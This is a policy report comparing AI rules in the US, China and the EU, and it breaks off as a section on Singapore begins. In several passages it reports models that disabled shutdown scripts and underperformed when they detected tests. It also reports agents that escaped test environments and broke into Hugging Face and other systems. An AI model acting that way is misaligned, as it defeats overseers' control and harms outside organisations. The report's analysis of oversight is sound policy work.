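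Their worry is reasonable, but it applies to every developer, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. The worry also has little to do with the two limits, since a contract clause can't make a model shut down. A model's training or filters can make it refuse requests, as in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The remaining reason is distrust of Anthropic itself, and the majority was far more willing than Lin to let Hegseth act on it.

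On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

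The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to defence contractors for their other business. Officials seem to disagree about the policy. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist on September 3 despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

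### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5. It gave officials a more ordinary way to end contracts with firms whose pattern of conduct conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies. It also covers subcontractors, so a developer could lose military work even if it had never signed a contract with the Pentagon.

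Ending a contract is much closer than blacklisting a company to what Lin said the Pentagon may do. An agency acting under the memorandum would not have to argue that an American developer might commit sabotage. But the memorandum lets agencies end contracts only where lawful, so *Umbehr* still applies, and a supplier could sue if it had evidence that the agency was punishing it for its public statements.

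The memorandum's effect on safety depends on who applies it. One official could cite its policies on reliable and controllable AI to drop a supplier whose model behaves dangerously, while another could decide that a supplier's usage limits make its model less controllable. The phrase "pattern of conduct" gives suppliers some protection against termination over a single refusal, but keeping the same limit in every negotiation might count as a pattern.

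### What other developers did

OpenAI's terms are the easiest to compare because the company disclosed some of the wording. Its agreement allows "any lawful use" and refers to existing laws and policies on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic had wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce. Tillipman explains that OpenAI's wording leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limits.

On March 2, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a stricter term, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. Tillipman doubts that the new wording settles much, because it bars only intentional surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the result included hundreds of Americans, the Pentagon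 could argue that it had not intended to monitor them.

OpenAI's technical controls may protect its limits better than its contract does. According to the company, its models run only in the cloud, and it operates and updates its own safety filters. A filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract dispute may take years and usually ends in a payment. But the public does not know which contract term would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request, and Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon would object.

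OpenAI's reasons for the changes are less certain. Tillipman attributes the new surveillance term to public backlash, which included the boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Altman admitted that the original deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor hours after the Pentagon had cut Anthropic off. Altman predicted that another developer, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted, but this was a guess and is not evidence of xAI's actual terms.

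Some of Anthropic's competitors and business partners backed it in court. Microsoft asked for a temporary restraining order, warning that technology companies would otherwise have to alter their products immediately. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity, and trade associations described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships. These filings show that the industry feared similar treatment, but they don't show that any other company would keep Anthropic's two limits.

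Within about four months of the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic for keeping limits on its models, the Commerce Department pressed the company to add more. To get the export restrictions lifted that had led it to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, which Executive Order 14409 had made voluntary. It also added a filter that blocked, in more than 99% of cases, the technique that had alarmed the government, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments.

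## China: a recommended standard enforced when services register

Since 2023, a Chinese regulation has required companies to file certain AI services with the authorities, and a formally optional standard describes the tests an applicant should run. The US Commerce Department had a weaker legal basis in June for keeping foreigners from using Anthropic's models, because the export rule it relied on may not have covered them. Most of the tests in the Chinese standard concern what a chatbot tells the public. They barely address weapons, hacking or loss of human control, which a separate voluntary framework covers at much greater length.

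### The duty to file

Seven Chinese central government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent discrimination, false information and output that the law prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system.

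Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures don't define the quoted phrase. A chatbot that anyone can ask about politics surely qualifies, and a tool that removes background noise from recordings probably doesn't, but cases in between are hard to judge from the text.

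Filing works much like a licence, although the measures deal with administrative permits separately, in Article 23. The CAC publishes a list of services that have completed filing, and apps must display their filing number, so sending in the papers is not enough. Officials have the discretion usual in licensing over what counts as enough evidence.

Some duties continue after filing. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This incident-reporting duty has no fixed deadline and covers only illegal content and illegal use, so it would not clearly apply if a model broke into another company's computers during testing.

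### From technical document to recommended standard

The interim measures don't specify what a security assessment should contain. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, filled this gap with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It set out requirements "that providers must follow" and required applicants to submit an assessment report when they filed. The document was not a law or even a national standard, but the filing duty put pressure on providers to follow it.

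The document left some room for other approaches. For each provision, a company recorded whether its service conformed, did not conform, or the provision did not apply. A company that used a different method could explain it in detail and provide proof that it worked equally well. American agencies are supposed to treat departures from their guidance similarly.

Most of the document then became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), was published on April 25 and took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, so large developers can presumably meet its thresholds.

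The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended standard, as does its catalogue entry. China's Standardization Law requires companies to follow mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with "GB" without the "/T", but only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Failing to meet GB/T 45654 is therefore not an offence in itself. However, the standard supports filing and registration, according to its introduction. A company that ignores it still has to satisfy officials that its service is safe, and the 2025 text no longer includes the passage on explaining an alternative method.

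Many of the numbers are optional in a second sense, because they are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Only two, a 5% limit on bad training data and a 90% pass rate for answers, appear in the main text. But the appendix classifies each test result as compliant or non-compliant, so applicants have little reason to treat its numbers as suggestions.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a start-up wants to offer the public a text chatbot built on its own model. It first samples each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards. If 31 of 500 sampled posts from an online forum (6.2%) contain illegal or "unhealthy" material, the start-up can't use the forum at all. It then filters everything it has collected.

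Next the company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding banned content, and updates it at least weekly. The library covers 17 risks. Eight mostly concern politics or public order, such as separatism, terrorism and pornography, and need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine are kinds of discrimination and need at least 100 each. Those minimums total 2,500, so the company can decide how to distribute the remaining 7,500 or more.

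It also writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refreshes it every month. The questions cover 31 risks: the 17 above, plus commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, harms to individuals such as defamation, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

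The start-up then samples the data and puts the questions to the model:

| Test | Smallest sample | Required result | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | 2% of the sample |
| Model's answers, checked once by people and once by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
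| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The 90% rate allows a hundred bad answers in a thousand, but the standard applies it to the model's raw output, before any filtering, so users should see fewer bad answers than the test finds. A model that declined every political question would do well on the first refusal test but fail the second.

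With a small sample, a model that falls short of the required refusal rate can still pass by chance. Suppose the start-up's model would refuse only 93% of a very large set of forbidden questions, which is below the required rate. In a random sample of 300, it would wrongly answer 21 on average, but about one time in ten it would wrongly answer 15 or fewer and pass. The standard sets a minimum sample size but doesn't limit how many samples a company can draw.

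### Who checks the results

Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself or hire an outside firm. If it assessed itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side had to sign the report, though one person could sign in two of these roles. Like an American supplier's certification, the signatures give officials named people to hold responsible.

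The company also writes its own test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It does not require new questions for the final assessment, so a model could pass because its developer had trained it on the answers.

Officials' own tests would guard against this. Applications go through the CAC's local offices, and the standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so they can repeat the company's tests. But neither the interim measures nor the standard specifies which questions local officials should ask, or how many. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with inspections, which includes explaining where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system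 that combines company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

If officials keep their test questions private, developers can't train their models on them. Applicants can still read the test method and the pass marks, whereas American developers can't see either for the NSA's classified benchmark.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly. One figure from the regulator supports this doubt. Under the standard, companies should reassess a model after any important update, and Article 17 covers changes to a filing as well as new filings. Yet only one service changed its filed information in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 were on the list. Either companies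 made few changes they thought worth reporting, or they do not report most updates to the regulator as changes to a filing.

### How many services have filed

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) keeps two lists. A service that offers its own model must file for the national list, while an app that only calls a model already on that list, for instance through a programming interface, registers with a local office. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

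App registrations are growing much faster than service filings. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported that 120 services filed and 68 apps registered in May and June. In September and October, 133 services filed and 224 apps registered. More and more products therefore depend on tests that someone else ran on the underlying model. This saves small app makers a lot of work, but the model's tests can't show what happens when an app gives the model new instructions or tools.

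In 2026 the regulator's notices also listed newer kinds of product. Ten generative AI services that run on the phone itself completed filing between July and October, according to Yicai and the CAC. One service that imitates human interaction did so in September or October. Products of that kind have drawn stricter rules too, including the ban on AI partners for minors reported in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. (AI Safety in China is a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.)

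It's much harder to find out how long approval takes. The interim measures set no time limit, and the CAC's notices don't include the dates on which companies applied. About two services a day completed filing in September and October, but you can't tell from that rate how long each one waited, or how many applicants gave up or failed. The measures let users complain about a service that breaks the rules, but contain no procedure for a company to contest a refusal, so the company would have to rely on general administrative law.

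### What happens to unregistered services

Article 21 of the interim measures first applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. For services provided from abroad, the CAC can tell other bodies to take "technical measures", which presumably include blocking.

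Apps must show the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so inspectors and users can easily spot one that displays nothing. The November notice lists successful applicants but no refusals or penalties, so it doesn't show how often officials act against the rest.

In the earlier rule for when a firm gives in, F is the expected cost of refusing. For a chatbot company, F could include its entire business with the mainland public. American federal contracts rarely matter that much to a developer. If officials enforce the requirement even fairly often, complying makes sense unless the tests cost more than the market is worth. Foreign brands face the same choice. In November 2026, Yicai reported that Apple's AI service had completed filing for use on tablets and laptops.

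### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

On frontier risks, the 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in Chapter 4, and the assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so an applicant could complete the report without testing for any of these risks.

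Even this reference disappeared as the document was developed into a national standard. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the May 2024 draft did not specify long-term risks. The final text has no clause on weapons or loss of control. The drafters may have wanted only provisions that an assessor could check.

A determined tester could still fit some weapons questions under the 31 risks, which include promoting terrorism and endangering someone's physical health. If the model explained how to make a nerve agent, an assessor could mark the answer as a failure. That would test whether the model answers such a question, but not how much it could help a skilled person who asked for the same information in harmless-looking pieces. The standard also tells companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and to watch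 for attacks on the model. These measures help protect the model, but they don't test whether it could be used to attack other systems. The American scheme for covered frontier models has nearly the opposite gap.

TC260 deals with these dangers in another document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the updates as a way for the CAC to maintain its influence over AI policy. Version 2.0, in 2025, added coverage of the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a system for grading risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It warned that models may learn the basics of such weapons from their broad training data, and it included a principle of ultimate human control, according to China Daily.

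TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on September 14, goes further on loss of control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI agents may launch cyberattacks nobody asked for while pursuing a legitimate task, and that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can foresee. Its list of supply-chain risks includes other countries' export controls, an apparent reference to American limits on chips.

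Applicants don't have to show that they have followed the framework. The interim measures predate it, and the 2025 standard does not cite it. But it may still influence officials. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory law but a yardstick regulators can measure companies against. Guidance often starts to bind this way. A local official could already ask an applicant about a risk in the framework, although the published standard sets a pass mark for pornography and none for self-replication.

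Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News in September that China still needed routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The 2025 standard already includes a requirement that companies check for backdoors, but this has evidently not been enough to make such testing routine.

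New standards could narrow the gap. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and the grading of AI applications by risk, according to AI Safety in China. The newsletter also reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab and chairs a standards group that first met in March, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Another issue describes a report that proposes eight standards on AI agents, six of them for the next one to two years, covering subjects such as security testing. The report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also discusses limits on autonomy and human intervention. TC260-003 took 14 months to become a national standard, so at a similar speed some of the agent standards could be ready in 2027 or 2028.

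Risks from the models may rise before then. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that its indices of frontier risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to headlines listed by Wagner and Lindblad (2026). Concordia does this monitoring itself, separately from the filing system.

### Models that never go through filing

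Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer could therefore finish its most capable model and use it for its own research for months before the filing rules applied. Some of the dangers in Framework 3.0, such as a model escaping from a test environment, can arise during that period.

The measures are less clear about business use and don't explain when a business customer becomes part of "the public". A bank that runs a model only for its own staff appears to be exempt. However, the measures count a company that offers generative AI through a programming interface as a provider, so a developer that sells access to app makers may have to file even if it has no chatbot of its own.

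Open-weight models raise a bigger problem. The interim measures regulate services and don't mention weights. On a plain reading, a developer that posts weights for public download has not yet offered a service that generates content. If it runs a public chatbot on the same model, it has to file the chatbot. Another company that uses the weights to run a service for the mainland public has to file that service too. Someone who downloads and uses the weights in another country has no duty under the Chinese rules.

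Most of what an applicant shows the regulator would not protect that foreign user. The keyword filters and the staff who monitor conversations are part of the service, not the model. The tests of training data and raw output apply to the model, but users can retrain an open model to remove the refusals it learned. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that people can strip out or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers can't repair every copy.

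For models that run on a phone, the 2025 standard requires the phone to carry a security module that checks generated content and keeps logs, and to receive updates whenever it is online. This could work when a manufacturer controls the finished product, but not when the model is a file that anyone can copy.

Chinese developers argue that openness also has safety benefits, partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify open models for defensive work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This is a good argument for defenders skilled enough to use the models, but attackers get the same files. One compromise is to give selected users access before publishing the weights, so the developer can find problems while it can still withdraw the model. Wagner and Lindblad reported in September that the Chinese model GLM-5.3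 had a staged release, but neither the interim measures nor the 2025 standard requires one.

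## The European Union's code of practice: lighter supervision for signatories

Like China, the European Union combines binding law with voluntary guidance, but a developer in the EU doesn't need official permission to release a general-purpose model. The AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary code of practice offers one accepted way to meet them. Companies that sign the code get simpler supervision, while those that decline must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

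### Four duties and one way to meet them

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under Article 53, developers must document their models, give information about them to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts open-source models from some of these requirements.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", which broadly means dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties are brief, as a summary by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, shows. The code of practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, describes them in more detail.

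| Duty under Article 55 | What the code adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Evaluations at the state of the art, usually with outside evaluators |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | A written framework, risk tiers and a report to the regulator by release |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | A stated goal naming the attackers the company must withstand |

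Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. The code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, which correspond to Article 53.

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Those who follow neither an approved code nor such a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Only harmonised standards carry a formal presumption of conformity, so signing the code gives developers slightly less protection than a full safe harbour.

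### What signatories were promised

The European Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Commission also promised, when it invited companies to sign, to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

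A company that does not sign the code has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the code, so the code can become the standard even for companies that rejected it. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they comply.

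Signing may also affect the size of a fine, since Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The Act doesn't require this to lower the fine, so the Commission could count the commitments against a company that signed and then ignored them.

The pressure to sign is weaker than the size of the fines suggests, because signatories and non-signatories face the same maximum. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that this maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier rule for when a firm gives in, the expected cost of refusing (F) therefore includes only the extra risk from declining the code.

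Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion thinks that declining to sign would raise its chance of the maximum fine, €600 million, from 2% to 4%. That adds €12 million to F. If declining would also mean spending €3 million on a gap analysis and answering extra requests, the company should sign only if the code's additional measures cost less than €15 million, leaving reputation aside. A company that already does most of what the code describes would readily sign.

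### The dangers a developer must examine

The safety and security chapter concerns very few companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 developers would have models with systemic risk, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could capture hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

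Appendix 1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four risks that every signatory to the chapter must examine:

- helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- escaping human control
- enabling cyberattacks
- manipulating people harmfully

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. On paper, the code covers far more of the dangers from frontier models than the American testing order or the Chinese filing standard does.

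For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also sets tiers of increasing danger, including at least one the model has not reached. A biology tier might describe a model that helps a novice follow a published protocol, and a higher tier might describe one that helps an expert design something new. The developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it may not release the model until it has reduced the danger and repeated the assessment.

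The European chapter's weakness is that the developer defines "acceptable". Unlike the Chinese standard, it has no pass marks that an official can check, so a signatory could set a tier too high and still justify it convincingly. But a pass mark for a danger nobody has measured well would be arbitrary, and the chapter does require the company to put its reasoning on record before an accident.

### One release, step by step

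Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on March 1 that a model in training will cross the threshold, and plans to release it on June 1.

1. By March 29, it must settle its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages these risks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must receive an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. During training, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance, such as a certain amount of computing.
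3. Before June 1, it completes the full assessment of every risk.
4. By June 1, it gives the AI Office a Model Report. This explains why the risks are acceptable, what the tests found, which protections are in place and how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can look past the scores.
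5. By December 1, it updates the report, if the model is still among its most capable and has changed.

The developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies a shorter one on time and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. Officials might therefore not see the full test results until three weeks after customers start using the model. The main difference from a licence is that no step requires officials' approval. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it would have to act after receiving the report.

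### Outside evaluators

Before release, both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The company can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if an early search found no qualified evaluators. Either way, it must justify the omission in the Model Report.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safety restrictions and, where available, the model's written reasoning. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, evaluators learn little about what information it could give to users who get around the refusals. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

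These rights are stronger than those researchers have under the American testing agreements, which give the government access. But the company writes the selection criteria, and the chapter doesn't define an adequate number of evaluators. A developer could choose two friendly ones and argue that it had complied.

### Serious incidents

The code gives a company the following time to make an initial report, counted from when it learns that its model was involved:

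| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a practical reason for reporting, which is that warning signs are often scattered and easily lost by the time a company notices the incident.

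The cybersecurity row is the most important addition. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3, covers the other harms in the table but doesn't mention hacking. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

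OpenAI has reported less about other events. In September, independent researchers alleged that its agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI also filed none when its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

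That reading may be permissible. The code's deadlines apply when a model has led to a serious breach, and a failed attempt is at most a near miss. A signatory must update its Model Report if a near miss undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, but the company itself decides whether it does. The law firm Latham & Watkins had already complained in *EU AI Act* that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting incidents.

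It is also unclear whether the Act covers testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers cite this exemption to argue that the Act doesn't reach the summer's incidents. The code's reporting commitment covers the whole life of a model, including development. But the Commission can't fine a company for breaking a promise that goes further than the Act, so the commitment may be unenforceable during testing, when this kind of incident has been happening.

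### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, Euronews reported on August 1, 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's current list has 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model to which the safety chapter would apply. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of frontier safety.

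xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. It must show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by other means. That a company can pick its chapters is useful for safety policy, because an objection to copyright rules needn't cost the regulator a commitment on weapons testing.

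Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek haven't signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All four companies are still bound by the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

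### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). That information included the summary of training data that the Act requires.

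The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2. The office can now demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A regulation on how it runs evaluations and proceedings to impose fines followed on August 10. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a recent amending law, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but left these dates unchanged (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

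On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said they covered how the most advanced developers protect models against theft, give outside evaluators access, and monitor how people use models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine for not answering.

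In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but officials had judged the documents insufficient. On October 9 the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped control. The enforcement reported so far consists of questions, with no fine or order to withdraw a model.

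The AI Office has too few staff for anything more ambitious. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the chapter's lead drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, which may help officials learn of problems that developers don't report.

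### Have signatories had an easier time?

There is little public evidence that signatories receive lighter supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and both reportedly received formal requests. Virkkunen said that some developers didn't get one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, a reason that has more to do with cooperation than with signing. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

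Meta would be a useful comparison, since it refused to sign and one of its models also breached another company's systems during testing. But Virkkunen hasn't named the recipients, and Meta didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether it was one. Signing may still have made the questions easier to answer. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials now expect companies to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. A signatory can send the framework and reports it has already prepared, while a company like Meta has to explain its alternative to officials who already have the code in mind.

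### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Meta's complaint has some basis. Article 55 does not mention company boards, but the code commits signatories to defining responsibility for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation, including the board. The code also goes beyond the article's wording by committing them to give outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Latham & Watkins argues that the code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures may conflict with the way companies already work.

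The best reply is that Article 55 can't be applied without this kind of detail. A company told to "assess and mitigate" catastrophic risks has to decide who assesses them and whether that person can overrule the product team. The code's provision on responsibilities describes one set-up that officials will presume to be sufficient, including a board committee for oversight and a risk executive with no role in product development, but signatories may choose another. Companies that dislike the whole approach can decline to sign, as Meta did.

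The code still influences companies that don't sign it, because their gap analysis starts from the code. The guidance is also becoming more detailed. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment about responsibilities, with a checklist. A company that wants to know what Article 55 means for its board can now consult this report, which interprets a voluntary code that in turn explains the law. Parrillo found something similar in American agencies, where following the official's preferred method is usually easier than defending another.

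European companies have better protection against an overreaching official than American developers do under the order on covered models. They can read the code before deciding whether to sign it, and they can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine. The drawback is that one body, the AI Office, oversees the code, chairs the taskforce of signatories and has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A company that objects to the office's interpretation of the code can't turn to another regulator.

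### The code without the law

The year before August 2026 is a rough test of what the code achieves without the Act's enforcement powers, which took effect that month. Most of the leading American developers had signed, but the larger companies still hesitated to give the AI Office information. Two days before the powers took effect, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) described how OpenAI had set out how its practices matched the code. The power to demand answers and fine companies that refuse comes from the Act, as does the underlying duty to report serious incidents.

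The code makes those powers usable by listing dangers, requiring a report on each model and setting deadlines in days. Officials can easily check whether a company met a five-day deadline, while a requirement to report "without undue delay" invites long disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic might well have tested their models for weapons and hacking abilities without the code, since both were already sharing models with the American government. The clearer gain is that European officials receive the results, in a comparable form, for every new frontier model that a signatory releases. With 36 evaluators, they may struggle to read them closely.

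## Singapore: guidelines that count in the supervision of banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, supervises the banks, insurers and payment companies that buy from AI model developers. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it doesn't supervise the developers directly. On October 7, 2026, MAS issued guidelines on how these financial firms should manage the risks of AI. It can't fine a firm for departing from the guidelines, but it can lower its assessment of the firm, which banks have many reasons to avoid.

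### What a MAS guideline is

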